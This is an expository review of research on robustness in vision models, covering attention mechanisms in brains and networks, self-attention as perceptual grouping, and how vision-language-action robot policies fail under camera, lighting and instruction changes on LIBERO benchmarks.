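Coarse input explains tolerance of blur well, since ordinary convolutional networks reach roughly human performance when regularly trained on blurred images. It can also account for some tolerance of noise and compression. Its effect on shape perception depends on the test. The full developmental diet closes about four fifths of the gap between the ordinary network's shape bias of 0.34 and the adult 0.96, but even with the strongest version, networks miss nearly two thirds of the hidden shapes, which people see easily.

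Coarse early input explains much less of the stability of human recognition under adversarial perturbations. Blur training gives only slight protection. The developmental diet does better but still leaves accuracy at 40% or below under the strongest attacks. The defence that gave a network several resolutions of each image at once also failed against attacks designed to account for it.

It is harder to establish whether coarse input makes *people* robust. Training on such input can give networks some human-like abilities, but networks trained on web images acquire some of the same abilities from variety alone. The cataract cases are the closest thing to an experiment on people, but they don't settle the question, because a child who has surgery at age four has missed both the early period of blurred vision and four years of seeing faces.

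## Selective attention in brains and in networks

Human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, so people must choose where to look. They can also favour part of a scene without moving their eyes, as when a driver watches the road ahead but keeps track of a cyclist at the side. *Selective attention* means favouring some sensory signals over others according to the current goal or cue. An ordinary image classifier cannot do this, because it processes a picture of a dog and a cat the same way whichever animal the user cares about.

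Selective attention can greatly improve people's performance on visual tasks. In *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023) asked seven people whether a briefly shown grid of four photographs contained a given target, such as a ferris wheel. They needed about 155 milliseconds to reach a set level of sensitivity without a cue, but 38 milliseconds when a cue showed which quarter of the grid could contain the target.

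### How attention changes neural responses

*Spatial attention* favours a place, and *feature-based attention* favours a property such as a colour or direction of movement. Feature-based attention acts across the whole visual field, so if someone is looking for a red cup on the table, neurons that prefer red also respond more strongly to red things on the shelf.

Attention of either kind changes the *gain* of neurons, the factor that multiplies their responses. The *feature-similarity gain model*, which the neuroscientists Treue and Martinez-Trujillo proposed, says that this factor depends on how well a neuron's preference matches the target. In the version that Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, built into a network, it is

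$$r' = (1 + \beta f)\, r$$

where $r$ is the response without attention, $\beta$ is the strength of attention, and $f$ is how strongly the neuron prefers the target to other things. With $\beta = 0.5$, a neuron with $f = 0.4$ responds 20% more, and one with $f = -0.4$ responds 20% less. Location counts as one more feature, so a neuron whose receptive field covers the attended place also gets a boost.

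The measured effects of attention on neural responses can be quite small. In MT, a cortical area specialised for motion, attention to a neuron's preferred direction raised its response by 7% on average, and attention to the opposite direction lowered it by a similar amount. Researchers find such effects most reliably in MT and V4. In earlier areas such as V1, the effects tend to be weaker and to appear later in the response, even though signals from the eye reach these areas first. A leading explanation is that the prefrontal cortex sends attention signals to later visual areas, which pass them back to earlier ones.

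Gain also affects the competition between stimuli. Many models include *normalisation*, which divides each neuron's response by the total activity of the neurons around it. Suppose a dog drives one group of neurons and a cat drives another, at 10 units each. If attention to the dog doubles the first group's drive, the cat group's share of the total falls from 50% (10/20) to 33% (10/30), even though its own drive hasn't changed.

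### Self-attention on three image patches

Self-attention in a transformer also multiplies signals by weights, but it obtains the weights differently. The network multiplies each patch's features by three learned matrices, which gives the patch a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, each a list of numbers. With these lists as the rows of tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ numbers in each query, the output is

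$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

Suppose an image has three patches: a dog's ear, the dog's back, and grass. To update the ear, the network multiplies the ear's query by each patch's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per patch. It then divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys, so that the scores don't grow with $d$. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. The table assumes that $d = 4$ and that each patch's value is a single number, such as how brown the patch is.

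| Patch | Query · key | Divided by √4 | $e$ to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 |
| Back | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 8 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 |

The ear's output is the weighted sum of the values, about 8.6. If the back's query gives scores of 2, 4 and 0, its output is about 7.8. If the grass matches only itself, with scores of 0, 0 and 4, its output is about 1.9. The network adds these outputs to the patches' existing features and passes the results on. In practice, it runs several of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices.

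The weights depend only on the patches and on matrices that stay fixed after training, so an image classifier receives no instruction to look for the dog rather than the grass. The network also updates all the patches at once and need not discard any of them, and even the grass keeps a weight of 0.09. *From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) contrasts this with the limited capacity of people. In a famous experiment, volunteers counted basketball passes in a video, and half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. People select partly because they cannot process everything, whereas a transformer with enough computing power can process every patch.

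The contrast is less sharp for models that take both text and an image as input, because the words of a question can help set the attention weights.

### Grouping similar patches

In the example, the values of the ear and the back started 2 units apart, but their outputs are only about 0.8 apart. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that self-attention mainly has this effect, making patches that match each other more alike, much as people see a row of red dots among blue ones as a group.

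They tested several families of vision transformer on 1,800 images of simple shapes, arranged in rows that alternated between two groups. The groups differed in one property, such as colour, size or orientation. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average outputs of a self-attention module for the two groups, along one feature, the grouping index is

$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

In a standard vision transformer, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each patch drew only on itself, red and blue shapes would have different outputs and the index would be above zero without any grouping. The formula supports the argument better.

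A second experiment looked for *pop-out*, the way a single red bar among green ones catches the eye at once. Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged each module's output over all its features and checked how soon the peaks of the resulting map included the odd item. In most layers of the standard transformer, the maps did worse than chance. On natural photographs, nearly all the networks gave the distractors higher values than the target, and older convolutional models built to predict what stands out did better. (Averaging may have hidden some successes, since some features could mark the odd item with a high value and others with a low one.)

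In a vision transformer, the query and the key come from different matrices, so a patch can match patches that look nothing like it. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that early layers of many vision transformers, especially those trained to classify, attend more to similar patches. They point out that attending to dissimilar patches can also help, because these supply context.

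Which patches group together depends on training. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) reports that in transformers trained without labels, such as DINO, the patches that best match a given patch are likely to lie on the same object. *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* uses this to model reaction times. People kept their eyes on a central dot while a second dot appeared nearby or further away. In the model, attention starts at the central dot and spreads step by step to well-matched patches, and the number of steps needed to reach the second dot represents the reaction time. Self-attention produces the groups, but the researchers chose the starting point. The model therefore supports the account of self-attention as grouping and shows how a goal could use the groups.

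### Attention maps and human gaze

Eye tracking provides stronger counter-evidence. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yamamoto and colleagues in which the attention of vision transformers resembled human gaze after training without labels, but not after the same design was trained with labels. Self-attention can therefore group by similarity and still highlight the places people look at. But people tend to look at objects, so a network that separates objects from background could match their gaze without having a goal.

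Testing whether goals affect attention requires at least two tasks. Christian and colleagues recorded the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some described the scene, and others said what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. The researchers trained four captioning networks on the same two tasks. Each combined an image network (convolutional or transformer) with a language network (transformer or LSTM) that weights different parts of the image as it writes the caption. An LSTM is an older design that carries a memory from word to word.

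The table gives the correlation between each network's weights and human gaze, as a percentage of the correlation between two people's gaze. It also gives the effective number of image patches, out of 196, over which attention was spread, and the correlation between the maps for the two tasks.

| Image network + language network | Match to gaze, person's attention (%) | Match to gaze, scene (%) | Patches | Correlation between tasks |
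|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional + LSTM | 89 | 89 | about 195 | 0.75 |
| Transformer + LSTM | 81 | 83 | about 195 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional + transformer | 74 | 60 | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| Transformer + transformer | 57 | 47 | 121–148 | 0.35 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 18–26 | 0.66 |

The networks that best matched human gaze spread their attention almost evenly over the image. They could still score well because the researchers used rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, so a nearly flat map with tiny differences in the right order scores as well as a sharp one. The human benchmark was also low, since two people's gaze maps for the same photograph correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.27. For scene descriptions, an older formula that marks visually distinctive places did as well as the best network.

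The networks with a transformer for language changed their attention between tasks even more than people did. This change came from fine-tuning each network for the second task, not from an instruction, so each network's two attention maps were made with different weights. The two language networks also differed in size and depth, which may account for part of the gap between them.

Christian and colleagues then used the attention maps to predict fMRI responses to other photographs. They expected the best predictions in parietal cortex, which helps prioritise places in the visual field, but predictions there were the worst of the four regions tested. The people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of each photograph and judged whether they had seen it before, so they may have prioritised different parts of the photograph than someone writing a caption would.

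### Adding biological gain to a network

Lindsay and Miller applied the feature-similarity gain model to VGG-16. They replaced its last layer with 20 detectors, one per category. Each test image showed either two photographs overlaid or four in a grid. The detectors' accuracy was only 64.4% on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids, compared with 50% for guessing.

To make the network attend to dogs, for example, the researchers measured how strongly each feature responded to dogs compared with other categories ($f$), and multiplied its activity by $1 + \beta f$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of attention. In the last convolutional layer, this raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid images and 22.8 on the grids. These are best-case figures because the researchers chose the most effective strength for each category. With very strong gain, false detections of dogs increased.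 The best results also required activity to change by about 28% on average, compared with 7% in the MT recordings. However, the recordings compared two states of an alert animal, while the network started with no attention.

Gain in earlier layers helped less. A feature that responds to dogs does not necessarily help the network report a dog, because later layers may use it mainly as evidence for wolves. Lindsay and Miller therefore calculated how a small change in each feature would affect the network's answer, and compared this effect with the feature's preferences. The correlation was only about 0.2 in the early layers and rose to 0.5 in the late ones. When they set the gain by each feature's effect on the answer instead of its preferences, attention worked better in the middle layers and equally well in the last ones. This raises the possibility that attention in the brain also depends,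 at least partly, on how each neuron affects the answer.

Fox and colleagues tested spatial attention in CORnet-Z, a network with four layers modelled on V1, V2, V4 and IT. They gave it grids like those their human volunteers saw and multiplied the signals from the cued quarter by up to 4. This gain helped the network about as much as the cue helped people. It also caused the receptive fields of later units to shift towards the cued quarter and change size, as they do in primates. Other researchers had proposed that these receptive field changes are why attention helps. In a brain the changes always occur together with gain, but Fox and colleagues could produce each effect separately in a network.

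The score is the probability that the network rates a grid with the target higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Change to the network | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Gain, with all its side effects | 0.80 |
| Shifted receptive fields only | 0.71 |
| Resized receptive fields only | 0.69 |
| Altered sensitivity within receptive fields only | 0.69 |
| Gain only | 0.78 |

Gain accounts for nearly all of the benefit. When the researchers applied gain at the input and divided it out at the last layer, the score fell back to 0.72. When they let the detectors read only the units for the cued quarter, gain brought no further improvement. Gain seems to work by making the relevant signals larger than the irrelevant ones before the network pools them. However, the researchers did not retrain the networks with the shifted receptive fields, so a brain that had always had such shifts might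 make better use of them.

A fourfold gain is far larger than anything in the recordings. Fox and colleagues show that a small gain could grow as it passes through the visual system. When they raised each response to the power of 3.8 and then normalised the results, a gain of 1.1 became 1.37 after a single layer.

Gain in the first layer worked well for Fox and colleagues but poorly for Lindsay and Miller, probably because the first experiment selected a place and the second a category. Convolution preserves the layout of an image, so boosting one quarter of the input still boosts that quarter at the end of the network. But an early feature such as a vertical edge contributes to many later features, most of them unrelated to a target category such as dogs.

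### Listening to one voice among several

In both of these networks, the researchers set the gains by hand. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, instead trained a network to use gains for the *cocktail party problem*, following one voice while others talk. The network receives a *cue*, two seconds of the target voice. It then receives a mixture in which the same voice says something else among other sounds, and it must choose the middle word spoken by the target voice from a list of 800.

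A simulated cochlea turns the sound at each ear into activity at different frequencies, and a convolutional network processes the result. The cue goes through first, and the model stores the average activity $m$ of each feature over time. When the mixture goes through, the model multiplies each feature by

$$g = a + \frac{1 - a}{1 + e^{-b(m - c)}}$$

Here $a$ is the lowest possible gain, $c$ is the activity at which the gain is halfway between $a$ and 1, and $b$ sets how sharply the gain rises. The network learns separate values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each stage, along with its other weights.

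For example, with $a = 0.2$, $b = 4$, $c = 0.5$ and a high voice as the cue, a feature for high pitch ($m = 1$) gets a gain of 0.90 and one for low pitch ($m = 0$) gets 0.30. If a high and a low voice are equally loud in the mixture, the high voice's feature is then three times as strong as the low voice's. The gain never exceeds 1, so selection works by turning features down, and normalisation at the start of the next stage restores the overall level. If both voices are high, they share the same feature and the same gain of 0.90, so the gain does not separate them.

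The researchers trained ten versions of the network on about four million examples in simulated rooms. None of the training data included human responses. They then gave the networks and human volunteers the same tests, 195 people in the main one, and averaged the results of the ten networks. The model reproduced several things that make selective listening easier or harder for people:

- **Voice.** Native English speakers did better when the other voice belonged to someone of the opposite sex or spoke Mandarin, and so did the model.
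- **Pitch.** People understood a single whispering voice about as well as a normal one. With two whispering voices, they did much worse than with two normal ones.
- **Place.** Word recognition improved when the competing voices came from a different direction. It also improved when the separation was an illusion, which researchers create by playing the other voice first from a second loudspeaker and a moment later from the target's.

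Like people, the model sometimes reported a word that the wrong person said, especially if the two speakers were of the same sex or the target was relatively quiet. It did so slightly less often than people did. The model was trained only to get the word right, so some of these mistakes are probably unavoidable when voices have similar features. Griffith and colleagues attribute other human mistakes to lapses of concentration, which the model does not have.

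They also ran the model on every combination of target and competitor positions to predict how people would perform. Horizontal separation helped the model much more than vertical separation did, and the model needed a wider separation when the target was at the side than when it was straight ahead. New experiments with people confirmed both effects. People scored somewhat higher than the model overall, apparently because they improved with practice during the session while the model's weights stayed fixed.

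To test whether the gains mattered, the researchers trained variants of their best-performing design. One had no explicit gains and received the cue as an extra input. It matched people less well, as did versions that applied the gains after normalisation, only at the cochlea, or only near the end of the network. The version with gains only near the end was the worst, and spatial separation did not help it at all. The poorer match when gains came after normalisation fits the dog and cat example, where attention weakens a competitor only because normalisation follows the gain.

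Gain has to act where the network represents the features that distinguish the target, so the best layer depends on the task. Lindsay and Miller got their best results in the last convolutional layer because features for object categories are clearest late in VGG-16. Late gains failed in the listening model, where features for voice and location are common in the early stages and features for words appear later. The effect of the gains still appeared late in the listening model. Activity for the mixture clearly resembled activity for the target more than activity for the competitor only in the later stages, and researchers also find this effect in the later stages of the human auditory cortex.

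These results show that gain is sufficient for human-like selective listening, but not that it is necessary. Griffith and colleagues expect that a large enough network without explicit gains could learn the same behaviour from enough data. The match also covers only the words that people and the model report, so metamers like those of Feather and colleagues might still reveal differences.

The model also needs a sample of the target voice first. People can listen for a friend's voice from memory, or attend to "the woman on the left" when asked. Griffith and colleagues suggest that the same gains could work from an internal representation of the target, but they have not yet built a model that does this.

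## Agents that act on what they see

Features that are good enough for labelling an object can lack the information a robot needs to grasp it. If a mug moves 10 centimetres to the left, a classifier can still label it correctly whether or not its features record the change. A robot reaching for the mug has to move its hand by the same 10 centimetres. It also needs information about how far away the mug is and which way the handle points.

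An agent's mistakes can also lead to further mistakes, because its actions change what it sees next. If a robot arm moves slightly too far, the next image may show the arm in a position that never occurred in training, which makes another mistake more likely. A classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't have this problem, because its label has no effect on the next photograph. Even if mistakes were independent, a robot with a 1% chance of making an error it cannot undo at each of 100 steps would complete the task only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$).

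An agent can also come to rely on details that happened to stay the same in training. In an early example from 2017, Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained a standard deep-learning agent to play Breakout well. In this video game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball. When the researchers moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, the agent's score fell sharply.

### From camera image to movement

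A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", and outputs small movements of a robot arm. Researchers call any such rule for choosing actions a *policy*. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, describe how several of these models work. In OpenVLA, a 2024 model built on a language model with 7 billion weights, one step goes as follows:

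1. Two image networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, compute features for each patch of the camera image, and the model joins the two sets.
2. A small network converts these features into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model processes the patches together with the instruction and outputs seven tokens. Three stand for movement, three for rotation, and one for opening or closing the gripper.
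4. Each token selects one of 256 intervals. If sideways movement can range from −5 to 5 centimetres, an interval is about 0.4 millimetres wide.
5. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats.

OpenVLA's developers trained it on over 970,000 recorded robot runs. They fine-tuned the image networks instead of freezing them, because controlling a robot requires fine spatial detail. Users usually fine-tune the model again on demonstrations of their own tasks.

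π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, produces continuous movements instead of tokens. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step, using the images, the instruction and the arm's current position, until they form a short sequence of movements.

Both models learn by imitating demonstrations. The training loss falls whenever a model reproduces the demonstrated movement, even if it predicted that movement from something other than the mug.

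### Seven changes to a table-top task

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated table-top tasks from 2023, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Several models now succeed in over 95% of runs. Fei and colleagues tested ten models after changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table shows the success rates of five of the models and the average drop, in percentage points, for all ten.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
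|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Average loss, ten models | – | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

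Camera position and starting pose mattered most. Some of the changes doubled the camera's distance or moved it as much as 75 degrees around the scene, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest.

Changes in lighting and background usually reduce success less, though OpenVLA's success rate fell by 72 points when the lighting changed. OpenVLA uses only an external camera, whereas OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant, also uses one on the robot's wrist. When the researchers blacked out the external view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. With both views blacked out, success fell almost to zero. The wrist camera also explains much of why OpenVLA-OFT tolerated camera changes, because the tests moved only the external camera.

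When the researchers added irrelevant objects to the table, several models still performed well, but moving the target object made them do much worse. This suggests that the models had partly learned the object's usual position, much as the Breakout agent depended on the height of the paddle.

Training on more varied scenes helped with the kinds of variation it included. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 extra simulated runs with new cameras, lighting, textures, wording, noise and added objects. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success under changes to the arm's starting pose, which the extra runs did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

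### Whether the instruction matters

Rewording the instruction reduced the models' success less than most visual changes did. To find out whether the models could interpret the new wording or hardly used it, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success barely changed on tasks that involve picking out one object, and fell substantially only on long tasks with several stages.

They then kept the scene but asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually picked up the original object. If a scene always came with the same task in training, the model could predict the demonstrated movement from the image alone, without learning what the words meant.

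Rewording the instructions lowered π0's success from 94.2% to 61.0% and OpenVLA's from 76.5% to 26.8%, so these models do respond to words. Fei and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that models tend to ignore instructions completely. The models may respond to familiar phrases without understanding the request. The difference matters most to a user when the request departs from the scene's usual task, which is the case the swapped targets tested.

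### The hidden position of the camera

Li, Jiang and colleagues (July 2026) report in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* that π0, trained on a single camera view in another set of simulated tasks, succeeded in 65.3% of runs from that view. Its success rate fell to 6.3% after the camera rotated by 15 degrees, although every object was still visible.

Their explanation is that the image and the action use different coordinates. The image shows where things are relative to the camera, but the robot needs commands relative to its own base. If $\Delta p_c$ is a movement in the camera's coordinates, the same movement in the robot's coordinates is

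$$\Delta p_b = R \, \Delta p_c$$

where the matrix $R$ describes how the camera is turned relative to the robot. To a camera behind the robot, "left" in the image may be the robot's left. To a camera at its side, "left" may be forward. The model never receives $R$ as an input, and if the camera stays fixed in training, the model can simply absorb one value of $R$ into its weights. After a 15-degree turn, a 30-centimetre reach in the remembered direction would miss by about 8 centimetres.

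That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model receives a new image after each short sequence of movements, and a hand that always moves 15 degrees off course still gets closer to the mug. But π0 also receives the arm's position as numbers, so it may have learned to convert the mug's position in the image directly into a position on the table. Moving the camera would make that conversion wrong in every later image, so new images would not correct the error.

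Li, Jiang and colleagues' remedy, CamVLA, predicts the movement in camera coordinates, separately estimates $R$ from the same image, and multiplies the two. They trained π0 with and without this change on views 15 degrees apart and tested it on views in between, all within 5 degrees of a trained view. Average success was 33.2% without the change and 51.4% with it.

On a real robot arm, moving the cameras by 15 degrees lowered the score of ordinary π0 from 63.3% to 16.0%, and that of π0 with CamVLA from 79.0% to 29.3%. The CamVLA version scored higher before and after the move, but it lost about as many percentage points as ordinary π0 (50 against 47), so much of its advantage was already there before the cameras moved.

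### A small correction to the features

Half a year earlier, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, had argued that camera shifts mainly disturb the image features, while the parts that reason and produce movements remain sound. They tested this on π0.5, the successor to π0, which succeeded in 48.5% of LIBERO runs from new viewpoints. (Under changed lighting, textures or noise, it still succeeded in over 93%.) They froze the model and inserted a correction after the image network:

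$$\hat{F} = (1 + \gamma) \odot F + \beta$$

Here $F$ holds the 2,048 features of each patch, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The correction scales each feature by $1 + \gamma$ and shifts it by $\beta$, the same way for every patch of every image. It has only 4,096 trainable parameters, but it raised the success rate to 87.1%. Adding 4.7 million trainable parameters inside the image network gave 90.8%, slightly more than the 90.3% from adapting the whole model using 467 million trainable parameters.

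The adaptation requires one demonstration of each task under the new conditions, so it corrects the model for a particular change but does not make it robust in advance. The result resembles that of the ResNet-50 on enlarged images, where the features were still good but the classifier no longer suited them, and retuning a few layers was enough.

The correction's success is weaker evidence about where the fault lies, because changing the features can reduce the model's final errors by compensating for a fault in its later parts. The paper's main comparisons do not include adapting the later parts alone, which might have worked equally well. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 scored 15.8% under camera changes, while π0-FAST, a variant that differs mainly in how it encodes movements, scored 66.4%. This suggests that the later parts matter too.

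The two explanations are compatible. After a camera is moved to a new fixed position, a constant correction may make up for the missing geometry, particularly in familiar tasks where the robot can nearly repeat a known movement. A handheld camera would probably need a new estimate for each image.

### Consistent actions or a corrected image

Another option is to train the model to choose the same movement from every viewpoint. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, made pairs of images by rendering the same simulated moment from the usual camera and from a displaced one. π0.5 learns movements by mixing a demonstrated movement $a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ and predicting the direction from one to the other:

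$$x_t = t\varepsilon + (1-t)a, \qquad u = \varepsilon - a$$

The network receives the mixture $x_t$ and the image, and its prediction $v$ should equal $u$. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between the predictions from the usual view $o_0$ and the displaced view $o_p$:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda \, \lVert v(x_t, o_p) - v(x_t, o_0) \rVert^2$$

The researchers masked the wrist camera so that it could not make up for the displaced camera. Success on the camera changes from LIBERO-Plus was 16.8% after training on the usual view alone, 79.8% after training on the pairs without the penalty, and 87.2% with it. Most of the gain came from seeing many views, and the penalty added 7.4 points without lowering success from the usual camera. When the researchers applied the penalty to images of different moments, success fell to 25.8%, so the benefit depends on correct pairing.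 In a small test on a real robot with the camera in a new position, the method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4%.

*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy frozen and changes its input. A second network redraws each test image as it would look from the training camera's position, and the policy acts on the redrawn image. Redrawing two views takes about 37 milliseconds, fast enough for a policy that runs ten times a second. Over three sizes of camera shift in LIBERO, this raised π0.5's average success rate from 69.9% to 94.5%, compared with 87.2% for fine-tuning the policy on varied views.

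The two methods' scores are not comparable, because Heo and colleagues kept the wrist camera and used different shifts. Consistency training needs matched views of the same moment, which are easy to render in a simulator but require several synchronised cameras in a real room. After training, the robot needs only an ordinary image. Redrawing needs no new robot demonstrations, but someone has to measure both cameras' positions, and do so again if a camera is knocked out of place. The redrawing network also has to guess at anything hidden from the new camera. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 491 simulated scenes with the same robot and table layout as LIBERO, which probably helped it on that benchmark.

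Their experiments also show that moving a wrist camera can reduce success more than moving an external one. On long tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 49.0% of runs when the external camera moved and in only 28.6% when the wrist camera did. For a model with features designed to capture three-dimensional structure, the rates were 82.9% and 5.2%. Redrawing the wrist view raised π0.5's success rate to 88.6%.

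### Changes before and during a run

In most of these tests, the scene changes before the robot starts and then stays as it is. The benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) has 22 changes of that kind and 20 that happen during the run, such as someone moving the target or a camera cutting out. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks. The table gives average success in percent for six of them.

| Policy | Unchanged | Changed before the run | Changed during the run |
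|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |

MolmoAct2 scored highest of the 17 models for changes made before the run, and LingBot-VA scored highest for changes during it. The two sets of scores mostly cover different changes, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of timing. Comparing the same type of change at both times is more informative, and the effect differed by type. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the camera was displaced from the start and in 60.8% when it moved partway through, perhaps because the model had a normal view for part of the task. When an object's destination moved, the model did better if the change came before the run (56.7%) than during it (29.2%).

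A policy can still fail when it receives updated images. When the target moved during the run, π0.5 succeeded in half of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 5.4%.

The camera results also depend heavily on the details of the test, and a model that tolerates one kind of camera shift may fail under another. π0.5 scored zero in all four groups of tasks when a camera was displaced from the start, compared with 48.5% and 69.9% in the two earlier studies of new viewpoints. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 15.4%, while the version without a wrist camera averaged 65.0%, the reverse of their order in LIBERO-Plus. The likely reason is that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* can displace either camera, depending on the task.

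Some failures come from timing rather than visual features. When one test left the images intact but delayed the robot's responses or altered the timing of its actions, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of runs.

The benchmark's results for combined changes should be read with caution. Several combinations lowered the success rates of five quite different policies to about 12.5%, or one run in eight, even though each change alone left them at about 70% or more. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so every policy may have solved the same task and failed the other seven, in which case the combined tasks themselves might be at fault. In another combination, π0.5 succeeded far more often with two changes (73.8%) than with one of them alone (19.8%).

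Fine-tuning π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight training tasks taught it to avoid obstacles in the test tasks, raising its success rate from 19.8% to 96.3%. With camera shifts, the rate rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. Li, Zhang and colleagues had recovered far more of the performance lost to camera shifts with a single demonstration per task, but they tested the model on the same tasks they had demonstrated. Correcting for a camera shift in a demonstrated task is evidently easier than learning a correction that carries over to new tasks.

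### From table tops to general-purpose agents

Real robot arms are also vulnerable to camera shifts, so the weakness is not an artefact of simulation. But the policies in these tests had usually just been fine-tuned on a few dozen tasks with fixed cameras and familiar layouts. This is close to the worst case, because such narrow training makes it easy to learn accidental regularities. An agent trained in thousands of rooms would have fewer of them to exploit. The large gains from varied views support this expectation for cameras, but the starting-pose result suggests that variety in one respect may not help with another.

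A general-purpose agent might also control a robot in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, produced some of the training demonstrations for *LIBERO-Pro2.0* using OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The model could evidently produce usable demonstrations in altered scenes, but the demonstrations don't show how many attempts failed.

The results are even weaker evidence about agents that operate computers. Such an agent has to convert a button's position in a screenshot into click coordinates, but both lie on the same flat surface, so the agent doesn't have to infer a camera angle. Resizing the screenshot changes the scale between them, which software can correct exactly. A redesigned menu is more like the moved can of soup, because an agent that has learned where the button usually is may click its old position.
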